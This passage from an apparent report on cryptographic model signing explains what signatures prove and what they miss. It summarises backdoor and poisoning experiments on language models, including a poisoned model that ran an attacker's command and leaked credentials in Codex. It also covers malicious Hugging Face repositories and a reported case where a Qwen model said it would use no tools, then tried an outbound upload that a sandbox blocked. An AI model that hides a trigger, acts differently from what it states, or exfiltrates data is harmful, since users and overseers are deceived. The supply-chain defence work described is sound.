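The tool stops with an error if it finds a symbolic link, a file that points to another file. The link's target could be outside the model's folder, where it might change without anyone noticing. Users can allow links if their storage system depends on them.

Signature files need an exception as well. The tool can't include model.sig in the manifest, because the file doesn't exist until the tool has signed. IBM's instructions check a folder that contains model.sig without telling the tool to skip it, so the tool evidently skips it by default. It doesn't skip other signed claims that people may add later. In *Add configurable exclusion of attestation files from model signatures*, ralphbean (2025) proposed skipping these by default too. In April 2026 the project put the change on hold until it had a general rule for exclusions.

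### The cost of checking a large model

Signing takes the same short time for a model of any size, because the signing key only processes the statement. Almost all the work is computing the digests. A model with 70 billion weights, stored in two bytes each, takes up 140 GB. Assuming a computer can read and hash 1 GB a second, hashing the model takes 140 seconds. The publisher hashes the model once, and each recipient must hash it again at every check.

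Parallel hashing can cut the time. Hugging Face, the largest public model hub, advises publishers to split weights into files of about 20 GB, according to Red Hat. That would give seven files here, which seven processor cores could hash in 20 seconds. With the tool's default shard size of 1 GB, sixteen cores could hash the 140 shards in about 9 seconds. The manifest would still be small, since 140 digests of 32 bytes each take up 4,480 bytes plus the file names.

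These times assume that the disk can supply data as fast as the cores hash it. Sixteen cores hashing 1 GB a second each would need 16 GB a second from storage, and a disk that reads 2 GB a second needs at least 70 seconds to read the model, regardless of the number of cores. On older spinning disks, parallel reading can be slower than sequential reading, so Sigstore suggests using a single thread with BLAKE3 on them. The tool ignores the shard setting when a user selects BLAKE3, because that hash function is designed to split its own work across cores.

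Red Hat hoped in 2025 that future versions would hash on graphics processors, which the machines that run large models already have. Sigstore's documentation mentions another possible improvement, a digest for each tensor (one of the arrays of numbers that make up the weights).

The time a check takes matters because one check isn't enough. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, recommend checking a model whenever someone uploads it to a hub, selects it for an application or uses it to make another model. CoSAI would check just before the software loads the weights into memory, since anyone with access to the disk could change them after an earlier check. Two minutes matters little for a server that loads a model once a month, but a lot for a service that starts new copies whenever traffic rises. Such a service could check the model once and then keep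 it in storage that nobody can modify. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces an add-on that checks models in Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines.

The publisher should sign early for the same reason. Mihai Maruseac, who leads OpenSSF's working group on AI, said in a 2026 OpenSSF podcast that interns had sabotaged other interns' training jobs by altering the saved copies of the model from which training later resumed. A signature made at publication would have been valid for the sabotaged weights. If the training system signs each saved copy and checks the signature before resuming, it can detect a change made in between. CoSAI recommends signing at the end of training and again at publication, so that a recipient can rule out changes between the two.

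### Who signs models

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says that since March 2025 the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue, and claims that this made NGC the first major hub to do so. The catalogue marks these models with a "Signed" badge. Users can download the signature and NVIDIA's certificate with one command each, then check the model with the OpenSSF tool.

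The certificate comes from the same service as the models, so an attacker who took over that service could replace both, just as Linux Mint's attackers replaced a checksum along with the download. Recipients are safer if they compare the certificate with a copy they saved earlier.

NVIDIA's example of a signed model is a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. NVIDIA signed it, so the signature shows that NVIDIA published this copy. The check doesn't include a signature from Meta, so users have to trust that NVIDIA was careful to obtain an accurate copy of the original.

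OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) describes a prototype for Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets. Uploading a model also signs it, through Sigstore, under the uploader's Kaggle identity. The site then checks the signature and displays the result, so neither uploaders nor downloaders have to learn a new tool. OpenSSF called the prototype an experiment in July 2025, but in the 2026 podcast Maruseac described signing on upload to Kaggle as something that already happens.

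Signing at upload is convenient, but it can't reveal changes made before the upload. Kaggle itself also confirms the uploader's identity, so somebody who took over Kaggle's login system could sign an altered model in the uploader's name, though Sigstore's log would show the extra signature. CoSAI's claim that model signing completely eliminates the risk of a hub altering a model is true only if the publisher signs with an identity the hub doesn't control and the recipient runs the check herself instead of relying on the hub's badge.

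IBM signs its Granite models but labels the feature experimental and warns that changes may break existing checks. To check a signature, users have to specify Granite.Preview@ibm.com and IBM's login service as the expected identity.

Hugging Face matters most because so many models come from there, but Schorlemmer and colleagues found that hardly any publishers there signed their work in 2023. In December 2025, ralphbean noted that Hugging Face had no feature to sign the models it receives, and that the OMS project planned to approach the company about adding one. Publishers can already upload model.sig as an ordinary file, but without a badge or an automatic check, only people who know about signing are likely to use the signature.

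To explain why this matters for popular models, Maruseac pointed out that several accounts on Hugging Face offer models named Llama. One belongs to Meta, and security researchers set up others to show that a familiar name doesn't prove who published a model. Recipients can use a signature to tell these models apart, but only if they know which identity Meta signs with. They can't do this if the publisher doesn't sign its models.

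### Versions

The tool came before the specification. According to OpenSSF's podcast, the specification followed because the tool is written in Python, and other developers wanted to write their own in languages such as Go and Rust without reverse-engineering its files.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| Tool 1.0 | 4 April 2025 | First stable release |
| Tool 1.0.1 | 2025 | Fixed the false "passed" message and restored support for checking some signatures from before 1.0 |
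| OMS specification | 25 June 2025 | Described the format independently of the tool |
| Tool 1.1.0 and 1.1.1 | October 2025 | Hardware keys, private Sigstore servers, BLAKE3, clearer errors, and the option to ignore unsigned files |
| Tool 1.2 | Announced in 2026 as coming soon | Features contributed by outside developers |
| Version 2 | Planned | Several kinds of signed claim in a single file |

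The older signatures in 1.0.1 came from early adopters who were using one of the project's test formats in real products. Version 1.0 used a different format and could no longer check their signatures, so the developers restored the old behaviour, including its bugs. Partly because of this, the developers now want each new format to remain compatible with the ones before and after it.

The package's listing for 1.1.1 still gives its development status as alpha, despite the "stable" label. PyPI (2026) lists a version from Red Hat, marked as a technology preview and updated in April 2026. A variant described in securesign's *Model Transparency* can also sign models packed as container images and print a model's digest without signing the model.

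### The plan for version 2

A signed manifest proves which files the publisher released, but not where they came from or how the model performed. CoSAI wants publishers to sign claims about these too. For example, a publisher could sign a claim that a model achieved a particular score on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions), or that model B is a quantization of model A, meaning a smaller version made by converting A's weights to less precise numbers. The recipient decides whether to believe each claim based on who signed it, and can stop trusting a signer who turns out to have lied.

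Under the current format, each claim needs its own file. Maruseac said on OpenSSF's podcast that a model that had gone through many steps could end up with a few weight files and tens of claim files. Version 2 is meant to put all the claims in a single file, and the developers won't release it until they have agreed on the format. Their first proposal was a text file in which every line is a complete Sigstore bundle with its own signature, so a laboratory that tests the model later could add a line without changing the others.

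This convenience creates the main difficulty, because anybody can also remove a line. Suppose that Marrowby's file has four lines:

1. Marrowby's signature on the manifest
2. Marrowby's claim about how it trained the model
3. Marrowby's claim of a score of 88% on a benchmark
4. A security firm's claim that the model failed its tests

A reseller who wants to hide the bad result can delete the fourth line. The other three signatures remain valid, and nothing in the file shows that a line is missing.

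Marrowby could prevent deletions by including the claims file in the signed manifest, but then adding a line would change the file's digest and break the signature on the whole model. ralphbean argues in *OMS model signature and other attestations* that the model's signature should therefore leave out other claims, and that recipients should protect themselves with a policy. A company could refuse any model that lacks, for example, a training record signed by the publisher. If somebody deleted that record from the claims file, the model would fail the check.

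A policy like this protects claims that the recipient expects, which are mostly favourable. It can't protect the security firm's line about the failed test, because a recipient who has never heard of the test has no reason to require a record of it. If the firm signed through Sigstore, the reseller couldn't delete the entry in Rekor, but the recipient would have to know to look for it. She could also require a recent test result from a firm she chooses, so that a missing result counts against the model.

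Some deletions of a publisher's claims are legitimate. In ralphbean's account of how a model moves through a large company, the security team checks the publisher's claims, adds its own and may drop some of the originals before passing the model on. A format that treated every missing claim as tampering would interfere with this work.

Another problem is how an older tool should handle a line it doesn't recognize. If it rejects the file, every new kind of claim will break existing checks. If it skips the line, it may miss a warning that newer tools would act on.

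The project also plans to sign datasets and the instruction files that AI agents read, such as AGENTS.md. The library needs little change for this because it treats a model as a folder of files, regardless of their contents.

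## What a signed model says about its behaviour

When `model_signing verify` succeeds, the recipient knows that a particular account or key signed a list of files and that the files on her disk match the list. The list holds paths and digests, and does not describe how the model will behave. CoSAI, which recommends signing, accepts that a signature does not by itself guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness, because these depend on the training process and the data.

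### Faults that were there before the signing

Suppose that marrowby-summary, the invented model that summarises notes, behaves badly although its signature verifies. The fault could have got in before Marrowby signed the model in any of these ways:

| Cause | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data | A stranger planted examples on websites where Marrowby collected its training data | Nobody at Marrowby |
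| Sabotage | An employee altered the weights or the training data | The employee |
| Dishonest publisher | Marrowby trained the model to do something its users wouldn't want | Marrowby |
| Ordinary flaw | The model sometimes invents deadlines that aren't in the notes | Possibly nobody |

In all four cases the manifest lists the digests of the faulty files, so the check succeeds.

Signing and checking each saved copy during training helps against only some kinds of sabotage. An employee who can change the training data doesn't need to touch a saved copy, and the system will sign whatever the training produces. The interns Maruseac mentioned on OpenSSF's podcast left other people's models with poor accuracy, which routine tests can detect, but a saboteur who wanted to stay hidden would change something those tests don't measure.

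Even after someone notices a behaviour, it can be hard to tell whether it comes from an ordinary flaw or a dishonest publisher. In October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere reported that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model from Alibaba, had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing. According to The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server*, Cohere had asked it to write a rule for catching malware downloads. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would use no external tools, but then tried to send a short placeholder text, which Cohere's sandbox blocked.

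Outside researchers thought the behaviour was more likely a by-product of training than a covert attempt to send data to China. Alibaba probably trained the model on thousands of practice tasks, and if those tasks routinely saved files to the company's Chinese cloud, the model would have learned to do the same by default. Critics also objected to Cohere's follow-up test, which gave the model the beginning of a network command and let it fill in the address. That steers the model towards the behaviour and doesn't show how often it happens unprompted. Cohere competes with Alibaba, though its co-founder Ivan Zhang said it was hard to assign intention. Alibaba's signature on the weights would have confirmed that Alibaba published them, but it could not have shown whether the behaviour was deliberate.

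### Experiments with planted backdoors

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. The backdoor survived the usual safety training. Training designed to provoke and correct the bad behaviour could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that it seemed safe in tests.

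The paper showed how an honest company could end up signing a backdoored model. If the company starts from somebody else's model, its own safety training may not remove a backdoor that is already there. The researchers had planted their backdoor on purpose, so the paper did not show that anyone was planting backdoors in practice.

Later experiments have been cheaper. In October 2026, ProjectDiscovery's *How abliterated models can get you pwned* described a backdoor that the security firm planted in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba. "Abliterated" models are copies edited so that they no longer refuse requests, and many people download them without checking what else has changed. ProjectDiscovery fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on a small set of examples, some of which paired a chosen phrase with a harmful action. It then ran the model in Codex, OpenAI's coding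 agent, which can execute commands on the user's computer.

The model issued the attacker's command in all 50 test prompts that contained the phrase, and in the run through Codex it handed over the project's credentials. In all 50 prompts without the phrase, it did what the user wanted. The total cost was under 50 dollars. Fifty clean answers are a small sample, since a model that misfired on one ordinary prompt in twenty would still pass such a test about 8% of the time, but they show that a short trial would probably not expose the backdoor.

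ProjectDiscovery also tried a smaller model, with 1.5 billion weights, on an easier task. With 15 of the 1,500 training examples poisoned, the phrase worked 75% to 98% of the time over three training runs, and accuracy on normal tasks stayed at 99% to 100%. The larger model needed 125 poisoned examples. ProjectDiscovery says this fits Anthropic's earlier finding that the number of poisoned examples needed stays roughly constant as models grow. Two models on two different tasks are a weak test of that claim, but if it is true, a publisher can't rely on the size of its training data to dilute a few planted examples.

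The backdoored model contained only the web address of the harmful program, and whoever controlled that address could replace the program months later. The model's digest would stay the same and its signature would still verify, much as a notarized Mac app can keep its ticket while it downloads malware.

A backdoor can be triggered by a concept instead of a fixed phrase. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes the same backdoor planted in five open models of different designs, with one small fine-tune each. Each model had to recognise the trigger concept from many small cues. AISLE's researcher says such triggers are harder to train because the model can learn the wrong cue. Once one works, however, defenders have no suspicious phrase to search for.

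*BadEngram* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), a study by the security firm Pillar Security and Fujitsu, examined how little of a model an attacker has to change. Some recent models look up stored values in a large table and add them to their calculations, with a "gate" that controls how strongly each value counts. The researchers changed only this memory system.

The first experiment used a small model of 14.2 million weights, trained to choose between five options. With the trigger present, it made the attacker's choice 96.6% of the time, compared with 0.1% on matching inputs without the trigger. Restoring the original stored values or closing the gates cut the rate to 0.32% or less, which is good evidence that the backdoor worked through the memory.

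They then attacked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next by changing 0.019% of its weights, this time to make the model comply with harmful requests that it would normally refuse. With the trigger, the attack succeeded 47.8% of the time on HarmBench and 64.0% on AdvBench, two standard sets of such requests. Without the trigger, the rates were 0.9% and 0.0%. These results are weaker than those for the small model. The researchers also trained a separate altered copy for each set, so the results don't show that one copy would do as well on both.

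All three groups altered a model that somebody else had published. If a recipient checks such a copy against the original publisher's signature, verification fails, because changing one weight in 5,300 is enough to change the digest. Fogel and colleagues assume that the victim loads the altered file, and they provide a program that detects the tampering before loading. But the signature will verify if the attacker signs the altered model under his own name and offers it as an improved version, or if the original publisher planted the backdoor.

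### Why inspection does not close the gap

Recipients could try to find a backdoor by reading the weights, scanning the files or testing the model. Reading the weights is the least promising. An analyst can disassemble an ordinary program and follow its instructions, but a model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers acting together, and an altered number looks like any other. Maruseac said on the podcast that nobody can tell whether a model is malicious by looking at its weights.

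Scanners can detect programs hidden in model files. Attackers have often used the pickle format for this. Pearcy (2025), in *OpenSSF Model Signing for Safer AI Supply Chains*, recommends scanning as well as signing, and points to SolarWinds, whose altered update had a valid signature. His employer, HiddenLayer, sells a model scanner, but the argument is sound. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, researchers at the security firm F5 Labs warn against treating a model hub's scans as a guarantee of safety. A scan for hidden programs would not find a backdoor like ProjectDiscovery's, because the model has learned to write the harmful command and the file contains no hidden program.

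Testing can reveal a backdoor only if a test includes the trigger. If the trigger is a three-word phrase from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are a trillion (10,000³) possibilities. A tester who tried a thousand a second would need about 32 years to try them all, and would also have to recognise the bad behaviour. An attacker can choose a longer phrase with no extra effort.

A tester with access to the weights can search more cleverly than this. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026) announced a scanner for backdoors in open-weight language models. Such scanners may well detect backdoors planted by careless attackers, but there is a mathematical reason to doubt that any scanner could detect every backdoor.

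*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors are undetectable, and its first proof uses digital signatures. Suppose a bank hires a contractor to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The contractor trains an honest model and generates a key pair. He adds a check that treats some details of each application as a message and a signature on it. If the signature verifies with his public key, the model approves the loan. Otherwise it gives the honest model's answer.

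The bank can test the model on as many applications as it likes, but to find one where the backdoored model and the honest one disagree, it would need a valid signature, which it can't make without the contractor's signing key. The contractor can produce such an application whenever he wants by adjusting minor details. The backdoor stays hidden because nobody else can forge a signature, which is also what makes signatures useful to recipients.

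This proof assumes that the bank can only submit applications and read the answers. If the bank could read the model's code, it would see the check. A second proof covers a bank that can see everything, including the finished weights. The contractor must use the bank's training method and data, and he controls only the random numbers used in training, but he can still plant a backdoor that the bank cannot detect.

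The results depend on several assumptions:

- The tester has limited computing power, and certain standard problems in cryptography really are as hard as experts believe.
- The attacker controls the training, or at least its random numbers.
- The models are trained on labelled examples, like the loan model. The second proof applies only to particular, fairly simple training methods and not to large language models.

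The theorem therefore shows that undetectable backdoors can exist, but not that the backdoors people plant are undetectable. Most of the experiments above planted backdoors by training on poisoned examples, which doesn't guarantee that they are undetectable. A recent paper makes this distinction in its title, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026). Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan also co-wrote a 2025 paper on another approach, subtitled "Backdoor removal without detection". Such a method would help defenders by letting them clean a model without knowing whether it had a backdoor.

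If a scanner finds a backdoor, the recipient has good reason to reject the model, but a clean scan shows only that the model has none of the backdoors the scanner can find.

### Different behaviour from the same signed files

Even a harmless signed model may not behave as it did when the publisher tested it, because its behaviour also depends on what the operator adds. The simplest addition is the system prompt, the instructions that the operator puts before the user's messages. If a reseller instructs marrowby-summary to recommend his own products in every summary, users get advertising from a model with a valid signature.

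The chat template also affects the model's behaviour. This short script turns a conversation into the single stream of text the model was trained to read, with markers that separate the speakers. The software that runs the model often takes the template from the model's files, but the operator can supply a different one.

A template can make an application run malware as well as confuse a model. In late 2026 the security researcher Düzgün scanned more than three million repositories on Hugging Face and found malware in five models advertised as uncensored, according to HeadTopics (2026), a Japanese news site. The account Mir2k had published two of them in mid-November. Both files had malware after the end of the model's data, but at first nothing ran it. On 26 November the account updated the template inside the files, and applications that loaded the new version then ran the hidden code.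 The malware sent passwords saved in Chrome, Edge and Brave to the attackers and used idle computers to mine cryptocurrency.

The template was part of the model file, so the update changed the file's digest. A recipient who accepted only the first version's digest would have kept the inactive malware but not run it. A recipient who checked only the publisher's identity would have accepted the update if Mir2k had signed both versions. Neither check would help if the harmful template came from the serving software.

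Quantization can also happen after the signature check, because serving software may round the weights to save memory as it loads them. If it rounds to the nearest tenth, weights of 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3. The signed file still contains 0.26 and 0.34, but the computer runs a slightly different model. Help Net Security reports a warning from Microsoft and NVIDIA that compressing a model can weaken its safeguards without making it worse at its tasks. An operator who tests only whether the summaries are still good would miss the change.

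Some files may also be missing from the manifest. Fogel and colleagues point out that the memory tables in one recent design can be distributed separately, so an attacker could replace them without changing the main model files. A signature protects the tables only if the publisher lists them in the manifest. In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next the memory is part of the main weight files, so a signature on all of those files would cover it.

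Operators can close much of this gap themselves. The OpenSSF tool signs any folder, so a company could put its system prompt, template and server settings in the same folder as the weights and sign them all together under its own identity. It would still have to ensure that the serving software used those settings.

### Carrying a test result to the deployed copy

A signature can link the model that somebody tested to the copy that a company runs, but it doesn't test the model itself. Microsoft and NVIDIA made this point in a joint paper on open-weight models, which Microsoft announced on 16 October (Scovetta, 2026, *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*). According to Help Net Security, the paper advises companies to "establish provenance before behavior", which means using a signature to confirm that they have the file the publisher released before they test it.

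The paper gives this reason: "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves". In ProjectDiscovery's experiment, for example, the backdoored model responded correctly to ordinary prompts, so a tester could not have used those responses to distinguish it from the original. Testing does not fully establish how a model behaves either, because it covers only the questions the testers asked, with the settings they used.

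If a model has no signature, the two companies recommend recording its integrity as an open risk. This is more practical than banning unsigned models, since hardly any models on Hugging Face were signed when Schorlemmer and colleagues counted them. Someone at the company using the model then has to decide whether to accept the risk.

Suppose that an independent laboratory tests marrowby-summary. Its result can reach a company that uses the model as follows:

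1. The laboratory computes the model's root digest, the single value that stands for all its files.
2. It runs its tests and signs a statement that contains the digest, the name of the test and the score.
3. The company computes the root digest of its own copy.
4. If the two digests match, the laboratory tested exactly these files.

The company has to decide whether to trust the laboratory, but it does not need to trust the website that supplied the model or the result. Pearcy makes the same argument for scans, because a signature shows that the deployed model is identical to the one scanned.

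For the same reason, the laboratory's statement should record the settings used in the test. If the laboratory tested the model with 16-bit weights and the company rounds them to 4 bits when loading the model, the file digests still match, but the result may not apply. It also may not apply if the company uses a different system prompt or template. A careful company would repeat at least part of the test with its own settings.

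Often there are few evaluation results to carry over. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed how developers had evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. They proposed four approaches suited to such models, and found that the developers of one family had followed all four, while most had followed none. More results may follow. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reports that NVIDIA released a set of testing tools, Model Risk Bench, on 1 December 2026. The Artificial Analysis Safety Index, a public leaderboard, already uses NVIDIA and Microsoft's list of risks. Its scores would be more useful to a recipient if they came with the digests of the models tested.

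### Tracing a bad model to its signer

A signature is also evidence of who is responsible. If marrowby-summary turns out to have a backdoor, Marrowby can't plausibly blame the download site, because the signed manifest lists the backdoored weights. It would have to argue that someone stole its key or took over its account, or that the fault came from its data or an employee. Any of these may be true, but they all concern Marrowby's own security.

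CoSAI's answer is to trust such a signer less in future. As with certificates for ordinary software, this works best against established companies. A signature can clear a publisher of blame for a copy that somebody else altered, but it is evidence against the publisher if the fault was there at signing. CoSAI therefore goes too far when it says that signing makes publishers "immune to claims of negligence or liability".

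The digest also helps investigators. After the Qwen incident, the security firm Check Point replayed the moment of the upload 64 times (*Backdoor or Confused Agent?*, 2026). Others can repeat the experiment only if they know which weights and settings it used, and a digest identifies the weights exactly. Even then, rare behaviour is easy to miss. If a model tried such an upload in one of every hundred runs on average, there would be a 53% chance of seeing no upload in 64 runs.

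Once someone has shown that a model is bad, companies can find copies of it by searching their systems for its digest, whatever the file is called and wherever it came from. If publishers also sign records of what they trained each model on, a company can trace a problem from a dataset to the models trained on it. Maruseac described how GUAC, an OpenSSF project that connects such records, could list every model in use that was trained on an outdated dataset. The same search would work for a poisoned dataset.

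Nobody can force people to delete copies they have already downloaded, and a digest identifies only exact copies. If somebody has fine-tuned the bad model or merged it with another, the result has a different digest and may still contain the backdoor. Finding the modified model requires a record that names the original.

### The two risks in numbers

To see how much verification can achieve, suppose publishers release 10,000 models and people download each one 100 times, making a million copies. Suppose also that somebody has maliciously altered one copy in 1,000 after release, and that one release in 10,000 was bad when the publisher signed it. About 1,000 copies are then altered, and 100 are copies of the one bad release.

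Now add a laboratory that tests every release and has an even chance of catching a bad one, and suppose that recipients avoid any release that fails. The expected numbers of bad copies are:

| What recipients do | Altered copies | Copies of the bad release | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 100 | 1,100 |
| Rely on the laboratory, without checking their copies | 1,000 | 50 | 1,050 |
| Verify the signature | 0 | 100 | 100 |
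| Verify the signature and rely on the laboratory | 0 | 50 | 50 |

Verification cuts the risk of getting a bad copy from about 1 in 900 to 1 in 10,000, because it removes every altered copy but none of the copies of the bad release. The laboratory does little good by itself, because its results don't apply to altered copies. The two work well together because the laboratory tests 10,000 releases, and the digests extend its results to a million copies that recipients would otherwise have to test one by one.

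The bad release is also easier to recall than the altered copies. All 100 copies of the release have the same digest, so people can identify any of them from one warning that lists it. The 1,000 altered copies could have up to 1,000 different digests, and people who never checked theirs may not learn that anything is wrong.

The table assumes that every recipient verifies the signature and knows which identity to expect. If only four in five did both, 200 altered copies would get through, and the total in the third row would be 300.

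The result also depends on the assumed rates. If one copy in 10,000 were altered and one release in 1,000 were bad at source, there would again be 1,100 bad copies, but verification would remove only 100 of them. The rates may also shift as more people check signatures. Attackers who can no longer get altered copies accepted have more reason to poison the training data, bribe an employee or publish a model of their own.

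## Telling an original model from a declared derivative and a tampered copy

A model that fails its publisher's signature check may still be a legitimate derivative. People openly modify published models and release the results, which have different bytes from the originals. If a volunteer shrinks marrowby-summary to fit on a laptop and an attacker plants a backdoor in another copy, Marrowby's signature fails on both files.

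The digest doesn't show how much a model has changed. Fine-tuning can change every weight slightly. Merging combines two or more models, for example by averaging weights of 0.26 and 0.34 to get 0.30. Quantization rounds the weights, and an attacker may alter only a few. In each case the new digest looks nothing like the old one.

Some fine-tunes are released as adapters, small files of extra weights that the software applies on top of the unchanged base model. The base model's signature still verifies even though the combination behaves differently, so the recipient has to check the adapter as a separate release. *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, from C2PA, an industry group that sets standards for signed records about media files, notes that an adapter only works with the base model it was made for.

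An honest derivative differs from a tampered copy in who signs the new file, what name it carries, and what its publisher declares about the model it was built from. An honest publisher signs as herself, picks a new name and explains what she did. Someone passing off a tampered copy keeps the original's name, or a very similar one, and hides the change. A demonstration in 2023 showed that the same weights can be an honest derivative or a tampered copy.

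### PoisonGPT

In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin describe altering GPT-J-6B, an open model with six billion weights from the research group EleutherAI. They worked for Mithril Security, which was developing a tool to prove where models come from. They used Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes a single fact by adding a correction to one of the model's tables of weights. They gave ROME the subject "first man who landed on the moon" and the new answer "Yuri Gagarin". They say the edited model still answered other questions normally.

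They uploaded it to Hugging Face under the account name EleuterAI, which drops the "h" from EleutherAI. They then ran both models on ToxiGen, which measures how well a model recognises hateful statements, to see whether a test would expose the edit. The models' accuracy differed by 0.1%. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because ToxiGen doesn't test knowledge of history and had little chance of catching the change. It still supports their main point that a hub can't screen uploads by benchmark scores, since the tester would have to guess which fact somebody had edited.

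If EleutherAI had signed GPT-J, the altered copy would have failed a check against that signature. Nobody could have run that check with the OpenSSF tool at the time, because its first stable release came almost two years later. If Mithril had signed its copy as EleuterAI, the signature would have verified, and a user would have had to notice the missing letter. Users knew the model should come from EleutherAI but had no signing identity to check for. Their best evidence was the account name in the web address, because Hugging Face lets only EleutherAI's administrators upload to EleutherAI's account.

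According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the fake page carried a warning that it was not the real EleutherAI and was only for research, but it did not disclose the rigged answer. After the researchers publicly explained the edit, Hugging Face disabled the repository. The researchers then directed people to a copy under the name of their company, Mithril Security, which still listed a gpt-j-6B model on its Hugging Face page in September 2025. The weights had not changed, but the new name and the public explanation made the copy a declared derivative.

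### The fake OpenAI release

HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a repository that posed as Privacy Filter, a genuine OpenAI model. The attackers copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, including the link to the real documentation. The only difference was an instruction to run start.bat on Windows or loader.py on other systems.

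The harm lay in these scripts. HiddenLayer describes nothing wrong with the weights. The attack worked in these steps:

1. loader.py printed fake training output, so that it looked like an ordinary model loader.
2. It called a function named as if it verified checksums. The function turned off the security check on web connections and fetched a command from a public text-sharing site.
3. It ran the command in a hidden window. On Windows this downloaded further programs. On a Mac or Linux the command failed without any message.
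4. The last program stole browser passwords, login cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and Discord accounts.

Because the command was on an outside site, the attackers could change the malware without touching the repository.

The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks the attackers almost certainly inflated these numbers. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had machine-generated names that followed one of two patterns, such as a first name, a surname and three digits. The number of real victims is unknown.

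HiddenLayer mentions no signature on the fake. If a user had checked the whole folder against a signature from OpenAI, the check would have failed even if the weights were exact copies, because OpenAI's manifest would not have listed the two scripts. The check could have passed if the user had told the tool to ignore unsigned files. The user would also have needed to know, from an independent source, which account or key OpenAI signs with. The name of the account hosting the fake, Open-OSS, was a simpler visible warning.

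HiddenLayer found nearly the same loader in six other repositories, all uploaded on 24 April 2026 under the account anthfu. Five had "GGUF" in their names, a file format common for quantized models. The label is a good disguise because people are used to getting quantized models from strangers and don't expect the original publisher's signature to match.

### Signed claims about the parent

The publisher of an honest derivative can sign a statement that lists the parent model's digest. C2PA's format, for example, treats the base model and the fine-tuning dataset as "ingredients" of the new model. Version 2 of the OMS format is meant to store such claims in the same file as the model's signature. Some companies already record a model's ancestry in the inventory formats SPDX and CycloneDX, but Sharif points out in a draft proposal for an internet standard that these records lack cryptographic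 verification.

Suppose an invented firm, Pellam Tools, fine-tunes marrowby-summary on legal notes. The root digest of Marrowby's model begins with c41d, and the new model's begins with 8e07. Pellam signs a statement that it made the model with digest 8e07 from the one with digest c41d. A recipient can check that Pellam signed the statement, that her copy has the digest 8e07, and that c41d matches the digest in Marrowby's signed manifest.

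If all three checks pass, she knows that Pellam claims to have started from Marrowby's real release, but not whether the claim is true. Marrowby's digest is public, so anyone can copy it into a statement about an unrelated model without Marrowby's agreement. Pellam could also name the right parent but leave out a second round of training, so she can rely on the statement only as far as she trusts Pellam.

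*Atlas* (2025) proposes a system for recording a model's history that is meant to rely less on what publishers choose to write. The systems that prepare the data and train the model run software that signs a record of each step. Each record contains the digest of the record for every input that passed verification, so a verifier can trace the finished model back to the data. If Pellam runs those systems, the recipient still has to trust Pellam, and the TanStack attack showed that a hijacked system can produce accurate records of a malicious build.

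A user can check some claims about how a model was derived by repeating the work. Merging and many kinds of quantization are fixed arithmetic, so the same tool, settings and parent models should give the same file with the same digest. This rarely works for training. Huynh and Hardouin note that randomness in the hardware and software makes it practically impossible to get identical weights twice. Under its published rules, Cisco accepts matching digests, scripts that reproduce the derivation, and official documents that name the parent and the method as evidence of ancestry. If the evidence is unclear, Cisco treats the models as unrelated, because wrongly calling a model a derivative could lead to a false accusation of breaking a licence.

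### Comparing the weights

Without a signed statement, a recipient can still look for signs of ancestry in the weights. In April 2026, Cisco released the Model Provenance Kit, a free tool that does this by comparing two models in two stages.

The first stage reads only the configuration files, which give details such as the number and size of the layers. If they match, the kit classes the models as related. Otherwise it loads the weights and computes five signals:

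| Signal | What the kit compares | Why it can show ancestry |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding anchor similarity | Relationships between the lists of numbers the models store for each piece of text | The pattern is unique to a training run and survives fine-tuning |
| Embedding norm distribution | The overall size of those lists | It reflects how often words appeared in training |
| Norm layer fingerprint | Small layers that keep numbers within a steady range | They hardly change in fine-tuning |
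| Layer energy profile | The overall size of the weights in each layer, from first to last | Separate training runs give different curves, even for the same design |
| Weight-value cosine | The weights themselves, in a sample of matching layers | Independently trained models score close to zero |

The kit combines these into one identity score, which Cisco judged against a threshold of 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1.

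The cosine is the easiest signal to work out by hand. You multiply each weight in one model by the matching weight in the other, add the results, and divide by the length of each list of weights (the square root of the sum of its squares). If the original has the weights 0.26, 0.34 and −0.50, an honest fine-tune with 0.27, 0.33 and −0.50 scores 0.9998, and an unrelated model with 0.40, −0.30 and 0.00 scores 0.006.

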